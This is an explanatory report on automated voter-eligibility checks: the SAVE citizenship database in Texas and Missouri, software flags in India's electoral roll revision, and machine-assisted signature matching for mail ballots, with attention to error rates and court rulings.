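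The state held records that could have cleared some of these people. The Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), which issues driver's licenses, requires proof of citizenship from anyone who registers to vote while getting a license, and it keeps copies. In December, Votebeat (2025) reported that hundreds of the flagged voters had registered there. In Potter County, officials asked the department about nine flagged voters and learned that three had proof on file.

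Travis County found that 26 of its 97 flagged voters had registered through DPS, but DPS had proof of citizenship for only eight of those 26, according to Votebeat. Immigrants can get a Texas license by showing that they are in the country legally, and some may have been registered to vote by mistake.

Accounts also differ on how many of the 97 in Travis County had proven their citizenship to DPS. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune report 11, while The Washington Times (2026) cites a county filing that puts the number at 65, so county figures like these should be read with some caution.

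ProPublica and The Texas Tribune surveyed the 177 counties with flagged voters and received data from 97 that had tried to verify the flags. More than 5% of the flagged voters in those counties turned out to be citizens. That figure is a minimum because many people had not answered their notices.

In Denton County, SAVE flagged 84 voters. Twelve proved that they were citizens, and 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not, but election workers had registered them anyway. The status of the other 58 was unknown, so the share of false flags could be anywhere from 14% to 83%. The elections administrator removed everyone who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed, but suspected that most people on the list were citizens.

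In March 2026, voting rights groups and some voters sued Texas for failing to check the license records first. Nelson wrote to USCIS in April with concerns about SAVE's accuracy. On May 4, about six months after the state announced the list, her office asked DPS to compare it with the license records. DPS finished six weeks later, on June 16, so the state could easily have had this check done before the notices went out.

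On July 29, Texas's elections director, Christina Adkins, told counties to immediately reinstate anyone they had removed who had given DPS proof of citizenship (Contreras, 2026, *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*). The state planned to send the supporting records over the following days, which pushed much of the work into August. The voters did not have to do anything to be reinstated. At that point, nobody could say how many citizens had lost their registrations.

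In September the state announced that nearly 600 of the flagged voters were citizens and that it had referred 117 other people for investigation related to noncitizen voting. State and federal officials also announced charges against seven people, as reported in *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (Contreras, 2026).

Nearly 600 of the 2,724 flags were false, or about 22%. Excluding the two groups leaves roughly 2,000 people, who may not all be noncitizens. Some could be citizens who had no proof of citizenship on file with DPS and never answered the notice.

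### Missouri: barred before verification

Missouri first used SAVE to check roughly 6,000 voters whom officials already had some reason to question, rather than uploading its whole roll. The results arrived by October 2025. In early November, USCIS wrote to Missouri and four other states that some people it had identified as noncitizens were citizens, and attached corrected results.

The state sent lists based on the corrected data to its counties that month. SAVE had flagged more than 1,200 people in seven of the ten most populous counties. The secretary of state's office said it would work to verify the flags, but told local officials to change these voters' status in the meantime so that they could not vote.

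County clerks quickly recognized some of the flagged names. In Boone County, the second person on the list of 74 had registered at his naturalization ceremony, and his form had the initials of the election worker who helped him. The St. Louis election board followed its attorney's advice not to change the status of its flagged voters. About 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the Missouri House that there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

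In January 2026 the state sent out shorter lists and told counties to restore the voters whom SAVE had flagged in error. St. Louis County's list fell from 691 to 133, and Boone County's from 74 to 33. USCIS gained access to passport data between the original search and a later one, which explained at least some of the changes.

About 81% of St. Louis County's original flags were removed after a second check. This is far higher than the known error rate in Texas, even though Missouri had searched only for people it considered suspect. The narrower search may have contributed. A list of people with some sign of foreign birth or past noncitizen status has a higher share of noncitizens than the general roll, but also a much higher share of naturalized citizens, whom SAVE is most likely to misclassify.

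Missouri planned to write to the people still on the lists and give them 90 days to prove their citizenship, three times as long as Texas allowed. Reporters asked Secretary of State Denny Hoskins whether barring voters before verifying the flags was a problem, and he said it was a "good point".

### The December 2026 study

Jack Friedman and Wren Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, produced the broadest assessment so far, using evidence from election offices and funding from the MIT Election Lab. In four jurisdictions with detailed data, 22% of the people SAVE flagged turned out to be citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026).

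The 22% is a share of flagged people, not of all voters. The subheading of *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) misses this distinction, describing SAVE as improperly flagging "at least one in five voters". Applied to the whole Texas roll, that would mean more than 3.6 million people.

The 22% figure is a minimum. Officials can confirm that someone is a citizen when they find a document, but a missing document proves little either way, so the true share of false flags is probably higher. However, four jurisdictions are a small sample, and their flags may not be typical. If the same rate held for all 28,635 flags the government reported, about 6,300 of those voters would be citizens.

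The figure is also almost identical to the one for Texas. A pooled rate would be close to the Texas rate if Texas supplied most of the flags in the sample, so it is safer not to treat the two figures as independent evidence.

These figures would miss any noncitizen whose file wrongly shows citizenship, because election offices investigate the people SAVE flags, not the millions it clears.

### Why an accurate search can produce bad lists

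Software that rarely makes a mistake can still produce a list on which half the names are wrong. Suppose that 2,000 people on a roll of 18 million are noncitizens, and that a search finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 citizens. It correctly flags 1,800 noncitizens and wrongly flags about 1,800 citizens, so an official can't tell from the flag alone whether someone is a citizen.

The table compares this example with two others. In the middle column, noncitizens are as rare as in Utah, where an April 2026 audit of more than 2 million voter records found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones, according to Friedman and Orey. The last column again uses 2,000 noncitizens but raises the false-flag rate to 0.2%. According to The Washington Times, the government reports a rate below 0.2% for E-Verify, the USCIS system employers use to check new workers.

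| Roll of 18 million, 90% of noncitizens found | 2,000 noncitizens, 0.01% false-flag rate | 470 noncitizens, 0.01% false-flag rate | 2,000 noncitizens, 0.2% false-flag rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 420 | 1,800 |
| False flags | 1,800 | 1,800 | 36,000 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| False flags as a share of all flags | 50% | 81% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.8% |

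Overall accuracy is again a poor measure of how well the software works. In the last column, the software classifies 99.8% of voters correctly, but 19 out of 20 of its flags are wrong. In the first column, it is no more accurate than a program that flags nobody.

The same problem affects the accuracy rates quoted in SAVE's favor. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who supports the system, told The Washington Times that 98% was pretty good for a government program. If SAVE had been 98% accurate across the Texas voter roll, it would have returned the wrong result for about 360,000 voters, or 180,000 at 99%. SAVE flagged only 2,724 people there, so nearly all of these errors would have to be noncitizens it had missed. Nothing suggests that so many are registered, and the Bipartisan Policy Center notes that audits have found very few. The 98% also cannot be the share of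 flags that are right, since more than a fifth of the Texas flags were wrong. Whatever the rate measures, an election office cannot use it to judge how far to trust a flag.

In Texas, SAVE is known to have wrongly flagged nearly 600 people as possible noncitizens, a low rate of about one in 30,000 registered voters. These errors still made up 22% of the list of flagged voters because registered noncitizens are so rare.

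An average over the whole roll also hides differences in risk between groups of voters. Suppose that one million of the 18 million voters in the first example are naturalized citizens and that all 1,800 false flags fall on them. Their chance of a false flag is then about one in 560, compared with one in 10,000 for the whole roll. The chance may have been much higher in Missouri. If all the flags in St. Louis County came from the search of 6,000 voters, the 558 names that later came off the list were more than 9% of the voters searched.

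### The case for using SAVE

Some of the flags were correct. Clerks in several Texas counties found people who had truthfully marked on their forms that they were not citizens but whom election workers had registered by mistake. Voting could have put these people in serious legal trouble, so finding such mistakes helps them as well as the election office.

Texas officials continued to defend SAVE after they found errors. Adkins said it had "some inaccurate information" but that most of its data agreed with the license department's. In her April letter, which Votebeat obtained, Nelson called SAVE "a critically important data set" and urged counties to use every available source to confirm a person's citizenship. Her office had not consulted the license records before sending the counties their lists.

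USCIS has defended SAVE in two different ways. In NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025), a spokesperson called it a "secure, and reliable way" to verify citizenship. Broderick claims more modestly that USCIS supplies information and the states decide what to do with it.

Broderick is right about who has the legal power to cancel a registration, but his argument assumes that somebody checks a flag before it affects a voter. In Texas, USCIS left that check to the state, the state left it to the counties, and many counties left it to the voters, who had 30 days to find their papers. Missouri checked the flags itself but suspended people's right to vote while it did so.

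The Bipartisan Policy Center study offers a better defense of SAVE, concluding that it performs poorly as the only test of citizenship but is valuable as an initial screen. The evidence fits that conclusion well. A list of 2,724 names is short enough for staff to compare with license records and original registration forms, and they could do most of that work before writing to anyone. Utah's audit also shows that a search can be useful even when it finds almost no noncitizens, because it gives officials a credible answer to claims that many are registered.

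Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal*, expects little effect on election administration and perhaps slightly more accurate voter rolls. The results so far support this view. According to Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026), officials in Texas and Arizona's Maricopa County, which together have more than 20 million registered voters, had identified 125 cases of noncitizen voting or referred them for investigation.

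Federal officials have sometimes claimed to have found far more noncitizens. In July 2026 Trump said the administration had found more than 250,000 on the rolls of Nevada and three other states. OPB's *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (2026) reports that more than a month later those states were still asking for proof, and DHS had acknowledged that its numbers were inflated.

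DHS claimed that Georgia had about 2,500 noncitizen voters. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that most were applicants whose registrations the state had already put on hold while it investigated their citizenship, and that only about 150 of the registrants flagged as possible noncitizens had ever voted.

### The courts and the position now

In June 2026, federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan in Washington blocked the expanded version of SAVE in a case brought by the League of Women Voters. She found that the way the system pooled and disclosed personal data violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law governing how agencies make decisions. USCIS paused some of the new features.

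The ruling did not stop states from investigating an estimated 24,000 of the people SAVE had already flagged, according to Votebeat's *Ruling that blocks use of SAVE system won’t help flagged voters* (2026). A different federal judge then ordered DHS to restore access to SAVE for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, because the department had promised it to them in an earlier settlement.

An appeals panel voted 2–1 against suspending Sooknanan's order, and the administration went to the Supreme Court. On September 25 the Court voted 6–3 to let the administration use the expanded system again for now. The majority reasoned that the order prevented the government from helping states with individual citizenship inquiries, which remain lawful in the 90 days before an election.

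Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that the majority had not considered the harm the system might do. She pointed to the lower court's finding that states might cancel the registrations of recently naturalized citizens or make them prove their citizenship before voting, both of which Texas had already done by then.

The Supreme Court's order came too late to have much effect on the November midterms. Use of SAVE is voluntary, and the 90-day rule blocked most states from large removals, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court lets Trump use revamped voter eligibility database* (2026). With the election over, that rule will not restrict a state again until its next federal election approaches. Until then, states can upload their rolls and act on the results, subject to the other limits on removals. The order is temporary and did not settle whether the expanded system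 is lawful.

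## Software flags in India's revision of its electoral rolls

In the Indian state of West Bengal, software run by the national election authority flagged about one registered voter in six, compared with about one in 6,600 flagged by SAVE in Texas. The Indian software applied fixed rules to family relationships rather than checking citizenship, and it used old paper rolls that computers had read and translated.

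The Election Commission of India runs national and state elections and controls the voter rolls. In June 2025 it announced a Special Intensive Revision, which rebuilds each state's roll almost from scratch. The revision began in Bihar, which had more than 78 million voters, moved to 12 more states and territories that autumn, and had reached Delhi by September 2026.

### What voters had to show

Every registered voter has to return a form, and the Commission leaves those who don't off the draft roll. In Bihar, anyone missing from the state's 2003 roll also had to submit documents for themselves and, depending on their year of birth, for one or both parents. The Commission accepted 11 kinds of document until the Supreme Court made it add Aadhaar, the national identity number, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court backs Bihar SIR exercise* (2026). Anand's *Yes SIR, no voters*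 reports that Bihar's roll lost 4.7 million names between June and September 2025.

The rules changed for the next 12 states. Voters who could link themselves or a relative to the 2002–2004 roll needed no documents. The Commission called everyone else "unmapped" and required one of 12 documents from them. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, found no written definition of "relative". Local officials took the word to mean a parent or grandparent.

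Booth-level officers, who each look after the voters of one polling station, began the linking by hand. They went from house to house with the old roll, looked for each voter's relatives and typed the completed forms into an app. Software then checked the links and flagged implausible ones as "logical discrepancies". In Uttar Pradesh, lists of flagged voters appeared on officers' phones around December 18–20, 2025, days before the draft roll was due. One officer who had finished the work had to start over.

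### What triggered a flag

The Reporters' Collective lists five triggers. The right-hand column shows how each could flag an eligible voter.

| Trigger | Eligible voter it could flag |
|---|---|
| More than six voters linked to one ancestor | One of nine grandchildren of the same couple |
| Parent less than 15 or more than 45 years older | A woman whose father was 47 when she was born |
| Grandparent less than 40 years older | A man whose mother and grandmother both gave birth at 19 |
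| Relative's name differs from the old roll | The son of "B.N. Rao", listed in 2003 as "Bhanu Nath Rao" |
| Voter's gender does not fit the name | Someone whose name both men and women use |

The limits may have changed during the revision. Officials in Uttar Pradesh described a minimum age gap of 18 years for parents and 50 for grandparents. The Reporters' Collective confirmed that the Commission kept adjusting the software in at least one state, and found no public manual showing which limits applied when.

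A clerk could apply all five rules by hand, although The Straits Times (2026) called the software an "AI-based algorithm". The Commission has not disclosed its methods, but machine learning was more likely used a step earlier, when software converted the scanned rolls to text and translated the names, since trained models now commonly do both tasks.

### Old rolls and two scripts

Most of West Bengal's 2002 rolls were in Bangla. According to The Reporters' Collective, the Commission digitized them, used software to translate them into English and compared the result with the forms. A reading error, an unusual translation or an officer's typing mistake could each make a true family link look false. eNewsroom's *From Banerjee to ‘Byneerjnzee’* takes its title from one such garbled surname.

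Bengali names have several English spellings, which remains a problem even if the text is read perfectly. National Herald's *Why SIR in Bengal stands apart* gives the examples of Mondal and Mandal, and Mohammed and Muhammad. Banerjee is an anglicized form of Bandopadhyay, and Krishnan's *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?* reports that Kalyan Banerjee, a member of parliament, told the Supreme Court that officials had questioned his son's registration because of this.

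If software reads each letter correctly 99% of the time, about one 15-letter name in seven contains a mistake. At 95% accuracy, more than half do. Exact matching would flag every misread name, whereas a program that tolerated one or two wrong letters would accept most of them. A senior state official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody knew whether the digitization was 95% or 60% accurate, because nobody had tested it.

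Mismatched fathers' names were the largest group of flags in the first official count, at 8,501,486, or 11.09% of West Bengal's voters, according to The Week's *First phase of SIR flags major inconsistencies in Bengal voter list* (2025). The state broadcaster presented them as evidence of irregularities in the old roll. Some may have been false claims of parentage, but the count does not distinguish these from spelling differences.

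Prabal reports in *SIR row* that the Commission has admitted that a technical glitch marked voters as unmapped after officers had linked them.

### How many people the software flagged

Internal records obtained by The Reporters' Collective show 13.1 million flagged voters in West Bengal in mid-December 2025 (17% of the electorate) and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh (41%). A flag that covers 41% of voters is almost useless as evidence that any one of them invented a family link. Even if one in 50 voters in Madhya Pradesh had done so, at least 95% of the flags there would have been false.

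Later totals for West Bengal are hard to reconcile. In a January 19 order in *Mostari Banu v. Election Commission of India* (2026), the Supreme Court of India mentioned about 14 million people who had received notices, including 13.6 million with logical discrepancies. But according to National Herald's *Bengal SIR*, the Commission said its scrutiny had cut the flags from 13.6 million to 9.15 million. The Court may have been given the figure from before this scrutiny. By either count, the Commission questioned the registrations of millions of people. It then withdrew many of the flags without a public explanation.

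Not all removals from the roll resulted from software flags. The first draft in West Bengal had already dropped 5.8 million names, eNewsroom reports, and drafts in 11 states dropped 37 million. Those removals came mainly from the house-to-house count, in which officers recorded people as dead, moved or absent.

The software also flagged voters unevenly across districts. The Wire found that officials called up to 30% of voters to hearings in some West Bengal districts where many residents are Muslim, although officers there had linked most voters to the old roll. Different spellings of Muslim names could produce such a gap, but the cause cannot be determined from district figures alone. The Commission could investigate it by publishing the flags and their outcomes for each type of trigger.

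### Hearings and appeals in West Bengal

In February 2026 the Supreme Court handed the unresolved cases to judges. By April the Commission had told the Court that the judges had rejected 47% of them (Roy, 2026, *Can't Interfere with Poll Results*). This is the strongest evidence that the flags found real problems, but the figure does not apply to everyone the software flagged, because officials had already dropped millions of flags and the judges also heard cases of unmapped voters. A rejection also meant only that a judge was not satisfied with the person's papers.

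By August 7, however, tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals, and 75,443 of those decisions (91%) left the voter on the roll, according to official figures in Chatterjee's *West Bengal SIR*. That is not quite the share of excluded voters who won their appeals, because a failed challenge to somebody's inclusion also leaves the voter on the roll. Jain (2026), in *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters*, reports that the Commission later told the Court that about 3.8 million appeals had been filed, 2.2 million by excluded voters and 1.6 million challenging somebody's inclusion. Chatterjee treats all the appeals as coming from excluded voters.

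In November Prashant Bhushan, a lawyer for the petitioners, said that about 93% of appeals against deletion from the rolls were succeeding. The tribunals may have taken the clearest cases first, so the rate could fall, but it is high enough to suggest that the rushed hearings before the state election excluded many eligible people.

Some excluded voters won their appeals only after the election, too late to vote in it. At their March to August pace, the tribunals would need about ten years to decide just the 2.2 million appeals from excluded voters.

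### Searching for duplicate voters

Since 2018 the Commission has also had software that compares photographs and personal details to find people with more than one voter card. Comparing faces normally relies on machine learning, but comparing names and ages does not have to. The Commission's manual treated a match as a lead, so officers had to visit the voters and offer a hearing before deleting anything. The deletion rules gave voters 15 days to respond.

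The Commission did not use the software in Bihar. The Reporters' Collective found more than 1.4 million suspected duplicates and other doubtful entries on the finished roll, though many people in a state that size share a name and age by chance. On November 24, 2025, the Commission told the Supreme Court that the software's accuracy was "variable" and that many of the similar entries it flagged were not duplicates. The Commission had last used the software in 2023.

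Eight days later, the Commission switched the software back on in the 12 states. Suspected duplicates appeared on officers' phones, and the officers marked each as "verified" or "uncollectable". Officials in two states said they had received no written procedure. "We are applying common sense and logic," one told The Reporters' Collective. The Commission's statement to the Court remains the best public evidence of how well the software works, but it contains no error rate.

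The southern state of Telangana had an earlier dispute of this kind. Officials there linked voter records to Aadhaar numbers in 2015, until a Supreme Court order stopped the national program. At the state election in December 2018, many voters found their names missing from the rolls, and the state's chief electoral officer apologized. Critics blamed software that had used the linked data to pick out entries for deletion. The number of eligible voters affected was never settled.

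### The Commission's case

The Commission wants to remove duplicates, people who have died and people who have moved, and Indian rolls contain many of each. In Delhi, officials recorded about 3.2 million of 14.5 million voters as permanently moved, 1.1 million as untraceable and 200,000 as dead, according to figures heard in court and reported by Lakshmi T in *SC tells EC to find the 43 lakh missing Delhi voters*. Even if only half of those records are right, the old roll was badly out of date.

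The family checks also have a purpose, because voters with a relative on the old roll did not have to show documents, and an ineligible person could exploit this by claiming somebody else's parent. Officials in West Bengal cited examples of this to explain the state's many flags, according to The Siasat Daily's *West Bengal SIR*. It is reasonable to investigate when seven or more voters claim the same ancestor.

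The stronger objections are to how the Commission used the results. It used untested software late in the process, gave local officers no written standard for clearing a flag, and asked voters to explain discrepancies that its own digitization may have created.

### What the Supreme Court required and decided

The Supreme Court of India declined to stop the revision in West Bengal but imposed safeguards. In January 2026 it ordered officials to display the names of flagged voters in public places, allow ten more days for documents, hear the people affected and give receipts. In *R. Siva v. Election Commission of India* (2026), which concerned 11.6 million notices in Tamil Nadu, it added that the lists must briefly state the reason for each flag. It expected the Commission to follow these directions in every state under revision.

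On February 20, the Supreme Court of India found the process in West Bengal stuck in a "blame game" between the state government and the Commission. The Court used its extraordinary powers to bring in serving and retired judges, according to its order.

On May 27 the Court upheld the revision in Bihar as lawful and proportionate. It held that a place on the roll creates a presumption of validity, but the Commission may still ask for proof. The Commission can also examine citizenship for electoral purposes, though another authority makes the final decision.

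That judgment did not cover the flags, which the Commission had not used in Bihar. According to Roy's *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR*, the Commission's lawyer argued in October that the Court had examined every step. Justice Joymalya Bagchi replied that the Court had allowed logical discrepancies in West Bengal only as an interim measure and had never ruled on their legality. By then the Commission had flagged another 1.9 million people in Delhi.

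On November 23 the Court ordered more tribunals for West Bengal and told them to hear deleted voters' appeals first, Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR* reports. Opposition politicians have asked to put 48 questions to the Commission, including who controls its central computer system. The Court will consider the request on December 9, according to Roy, in *Rahul Gandhi's plea to serve 48 interrogatories on ECI*.

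### Central control and the burden of proof

A county clerk in Missouri could recognize a name on a SAVE list and refuse to suspend the voter. Indian law likewise leaves local registration officers to decide whether a voter's eligibility is in doubt. In West Bengal, however, The Reporters' Collective found that central software generated the notices and that officers signed tens of thousands each within two weeks. An officer with 30,000 notices, working ten hours a day, would have had about 17 seconds for each. SabrangIndia's *West Bengal* reports that an association of state officials protested that the system was also deleting voters without involving these officers.

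Under central control, a badly chosen rule applies across a state of more than 70 million voters. Officers in Bengal know that Banerjee and Bandopadhyay are the same name, but this helps little if they lack the time or authority to act on it. A central office can also correct an error for everyone at once, as the Commission may have done when it withdrew millions of flags. The Commission did not publish the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fixed the rules or only relaxed them.

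The burden of proof determines what happens to flagged voters who do not or cannot respond. Suppose software wrongly flags one million eligible voters and 90% of them prove their eligibility in time. The other 100,000 lose their registrations if voters must prove that they are eligible, but stay on the roll if officials must prove that they are not.

Digital linking moved the burden onto people who were flagged, although Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar had said in October 2025 that it was moving the burden "from the citizens to the database". Sahidullah Munshi, a former high court judge, submitted his documents twice, including his passport, and officials still marked him "not found". They restored him to the roll after the case became public.

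In Delhi, the Court has begun to shift the burden from voters back to the Commission. In October, Chief Justice Surya Kant told the Commission to find the 4.3 million voters it had recorded as moved or missing, instead of holding them to a deadline.

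## Matching signatures on mail ballots

A mail ballot counts only if its envelope passes the state's identity check. In the 2020 general election, 31 states and the District of Columbia compared the signature on the envelope with signatures on file, according to the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project's *Behind the Scenes of Mail Voting* (2021).

People make most of these comparisons, but in some large counties signature-matching software, which often relies on machine learning, does the first pass.

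### From envelope to score

Dana Reed, the invented voter, signs her return envelope. A scanner makes an image of the envelope, and software crops the image to the signature and cleans it up. *A Prototypical Signature Approach for Writer-Independent Offline Signature Verification* (de Moura, Sabourin and Cruz, 2026) describes a typical version of this process, in which the program turns the background white, centers the signature and trims every image to 150 by 220 pixels.

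The software then fetches Reed's reference signatures from her voter record. She registered while applying for a driver's license, so she has only one, written with a stylus on an electronic pad. Someone who has voted by mail for years may have several.

The software measures features of each signature. Comparing the images point by point would not work, since nobody signs exactly the same way twice. In older designs, programmers choose the features. Some describe the whole signature and others describe parts of it, such as the direction of a stroke, as VentureBeat explained in 2020.

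Parascript, a Colorado company, developed the software that Reuters found in at least 29 counties that year. *Bleary-eyed U.S. election officials turn to signature-verifying software* (Dave and Sullivan, 2020) reports that the software runs each scan through seven algorithms that examine strokes, spacing and other attributes. The article calls this artificial intelligence, but the description fits both hand-built and learned features.

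Newer designs learn the features with a paired neural network, also called a Siamese network. Ramos Parracho (2025), in *Signature Forgery Detection*, an undergraduate thesis, trained one on labeled pairs of signatures. The same network converts each signature into a list of numbers, and the program calculates the distance *d* between the two lists. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, which in its usual form is:

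- *d*² for two genuine signatures by the same person
- max(0, 1 − *d*)² for a genuine signature paired with a forgery or with someone else's signature

The penalty for a genuine pair grows with the distance, while a mismatched pair is penalized only if its distance is below 1. After enough examples, the network places signatures by one person close together and others farther away. In the thesis, a pair counted as genuine if its distance was below 0.5.

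The program that de Moura and colleagues tested describes each signature with 2,048 numbers. To compare two signatures, it subtracts one list of numbers from the other and passes the differences to a second classifier, which produces the score. That classifier is the same for every writer. A classifier trained for a single person is usually more accurate, but it needs several of that person's signatures, and Reed has only one on file.

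Finally, the software compares the score with the threshold the office has set. It accepts envelopes that score above the threshold and sends the rest to staff, who compare the signatures by eye.

### How researchers measure the errors

The false acceptance rate is the share of forged signatures that the software accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine signatures that it does not accept. Where staff review every low score, a false rejection only flags the signature for them to check, and the ballot can still count.

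A stricter threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the two rates are equal at some setting. Researchers call this shared value the equal error rate and use it to compare programs with a single number. De Moura and colleagues report these ranges for several neural networks and two ways of training the classifier.

| Collection of signatures | People in the collection | Equal error rate |
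|---|---:|---:|
| CEDAR | 55 | 1.3–3.2% |
| MCYT-75 | 75 | 2.7–9.6% |
| GPDS Synthetic | 10,000, computer-generated | 4.0–7.7% |

These figures are based on a separate threshold for each writer, and researchers can find the best one because they know which signatures are forged. An election office does not know this, and using a single threshold for everyone usually produces more errors.

An office also has little reason to want equal error rates for forged and genuine signatures. Forgeries are very rare, so 3% of them might be one or two ballots, while 3% of genuine signatures would be those of thousands of voters.

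### Why laboratory results may not carry over

A program can match signatures very well in one collection and badly in another. Ramos Parracho scored the paired network by how reliably it ranked genuine pairs above mismatched ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. After training on two collections, the network scored 1.00 and 0.99 on new people from those collections, but only 0.53 on a third collection it had not seen.

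That one result is limited evidence, because the third collection was computer-generated and each test used only nine or ten people. In the thesis's other five tests that used full signature images from an unseen collection, the scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.95. *Quasi-Synthetic Riemannian Data Generation for Writer-Independent Offline Signature Verification* (2025) describes a more successful program, which did slightly better when it moved between CEDAR and a collection of 100 people signing in Bengali than when it stayed within one collection.

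None of these tests closely resembles signature checking in an election office. Laboratory forgers try to imitate a signature, and the tests contain about as many forgeries as genuine signatures. Someone who signs for a relative may not try to imitate the relative's signature. In 2024 Votebeat and the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting wrote to 1,798 voters whose ballots Maricopa County, Arizona, had rejected over mismatched signatures. Fifteen responded, and in two cases a family member had signed with the voter's permission.

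The genuine signatures also differ, which probably matters more. In CEDAR, each person supplied 24 genuine signatures, and the scans are high quality. An election office may have to compare a pen signature with a single one scribbled on a pad years earlier. Laboratory tests therefore probably understate false rejections.

The collections are also small. De Moura and colleagues note that studies usually cover hundreds or thousands of writers, while American officials counted 46.8 million mail ballots in 2024.

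Results from real envelopes would be far more useful, but according to VentureBeat, vendors did not have to publish their error rates in 2020. Without such figures, a vendor's claim that its software is accurate is unverified.

### Settings, envelopes and old signatures

In Colorado in 2020, the same company's software approved about 20% of signatures in Denver, 40% in Douglas County and 50% in Larimer County. Dave and Sullivan found that each county could set its own minimum score. Denver's elections director said other counties used the software too permissively and risked letting in invalid votes. Larimer's clerk said the county needed a lot of automation to handle the workload.

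The figures are six years old, and they don't show which county had the best threshold, or even that the thresholds differed. Parascript said results also depended on turnout, envelope design, scanners and the signatures on file. Two changes in Colorado support this explanation. Adams County's approval rate jumped after it printed a box around the signature space, which made the images more readable. Larimer's rate fell as more of its reference signatures came from motor vehicle records that were too fuzzy for the software to analyze.

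Such differences could affect a statewide race even if every office acts in good faith. Suppose staff wrongly question 0.5% of the signatures they check. If software automatically approves 20% of signatures, staff check the other 80% and wrongly question 400 of every 100,000 voters. If it approves 50%, they wrongly question 250. Denver leans Democratic and Douglas leans Republican, so voters who face more checks may vote differently from those who face fewer.

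Election offices have people review some or all of the software's approvals to catch mistakes. Colorado required staff to check at least 2%. Pierce County, Washington, checked at least 3%, plus the approvals with the lowest confidence scores, and two California counties checked every approval. A Douglas County official told Reuters that the software had never failed an audit in five elections. Only one official could name a mistake, in which the software accepted "deceased" as the signature of an Oregon voter named Denise.

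This record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the software accepted 20 forgeries, a random 2% sample of its approvals would miss all of them about two times in three. Reviewing approvals also cannot show how many genuine signatures the software failed to accept, or whose they were. Election officials told Reuters that they had not checked whether the software treated racial or other groups differently. Critics quoted by VentureBeat expected worse results for people with short names and people who do not write in English. That is plausible, but neither the counties nor the critics had measured it.

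Human reviewers also struggle with poor reference signatures. Votebeat reported in a 2024 investigation that about three in four people who had registered in Arizona in the previous three years had signed an electronic pad at a motor vehicle office. The state's training guide acknowledges that these signatures may be "blurry" or "messy", but advises reviewers not to spend time explaining away differences. Linton Mohammed, a forensic document examiner, called electronic signatures "useless" for this purpose.

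People's signatures can also change as they age or become ill. Asim Dietrich, a disability rights lawyer with muscular dystrophy, found that Maricopa County had questioned his signature, which had changed as he became weaker. He had to call twice before the county recorded that he had confirmed the signature was his.

The obvious remedy is to collect more reference signatures, and old ballot envelopes are a good source. But according to Democracy Docket, plaintiffs in an Arizona lawsuit argued that state law allows comparison only with a voter's registration record, not with envelopes from earlier elections. Under that reading, officials would have to rely indefinitely on the signature from the pad for someone like Reed.

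### Letting software accept but not reject

Every county in the 2020 Reuters survey had staff examine the signatures that the software could not verify. The San Bernardino County Registrar of Voters in California says its software gives each signature a confidence rating, and trained staff check any signature rated below its threshold.

The registrar says that the software does not determine whether a signature is valid. That is true of signatures with low scores, but if staff do not look at those with high scores, the software in effect accepts them as valid. The county's explanation does not give the threshold, so a voter cannot tell from it whether the setting is strict or lenient.

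The table illustrates the case for this arrangement by comparing three ways of checking signatures at a hypothetical office that receives 500,000 envelopes, nearly all of them genuine. It assumes that people wrongly question 0.5% of the signatures they see, that the software has a false rejection rate of 3% when it works alone, and that half the voters affected cure the problem.

| | People check every envelope | Software accepts 40%, people check the rest | Software accepts or rejects alone |
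|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Envelopes people check | 500,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Genuine signatures wrongly questioned or rejected | 2,500 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Votes lost after cure | 1,250 | 750 | 7,500 |

If software with a respectable error rate in laboratory tests made decisions alone, ten times as many votes would be lost as with software that can only accept signatures. All 15,000 voters would lose their votes if they had no chance to cure their ballots.

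The middle column may be too optimistic. It uses the same 0.5% human error rate even though the software has already removed the clearest matches. If all 2,500 signatures that people would wrongly question are among the 300,000 left over, the software saves no votes.

The software would still save a lot of work. According to Reuters, human reviewers check two or three signatures a minute and the software checks 1,000, so one person would need about 1,300 hours to check the other 200,000 envelopes. An office could use that time to examine doubtful signatures more closely or to contact more voters.

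The software accepts a forged signature without review if it scores above the match threshold. According to VentureBeat, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission advised offices to set the software to accept only nearly perfect matches and to have people check a sample, but did not specify an acceptable error rate or sample size.

The software may also influence the people who review the signatures it flags. Election experts told Reuters that this was one reason to study its results. A reviewer who knows that an envelope failed the software's check could easily be more inclined to reject it. Hiding the software's score from reviewers and mixing in some envelopes that it accepted would reduce this risk.

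There is some evidence that software raises rejections when people do not check it. VentureBeat cites a 2020 Stanford study that found automated matching raised the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, or 74%, in California counties without human review. An increase is plausible, but the reported size is doubtful because these figures imply a starting rate of about 2.3%, roughly three times Washington State's rate in 2020, and the counties in the Reuters survey all said they had human review.

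### Washington State's audit of human decisions

Human reviewers also have thresholds, though nobody writes them down as numbers. The Washington State Auditor's *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates* (2022) examined the 2020 general election, in which about 4.2 million people voted, nearly all by mail. Excluding late ballots, counties rejected 0.72% of ballots because the signature was missing or did not match.

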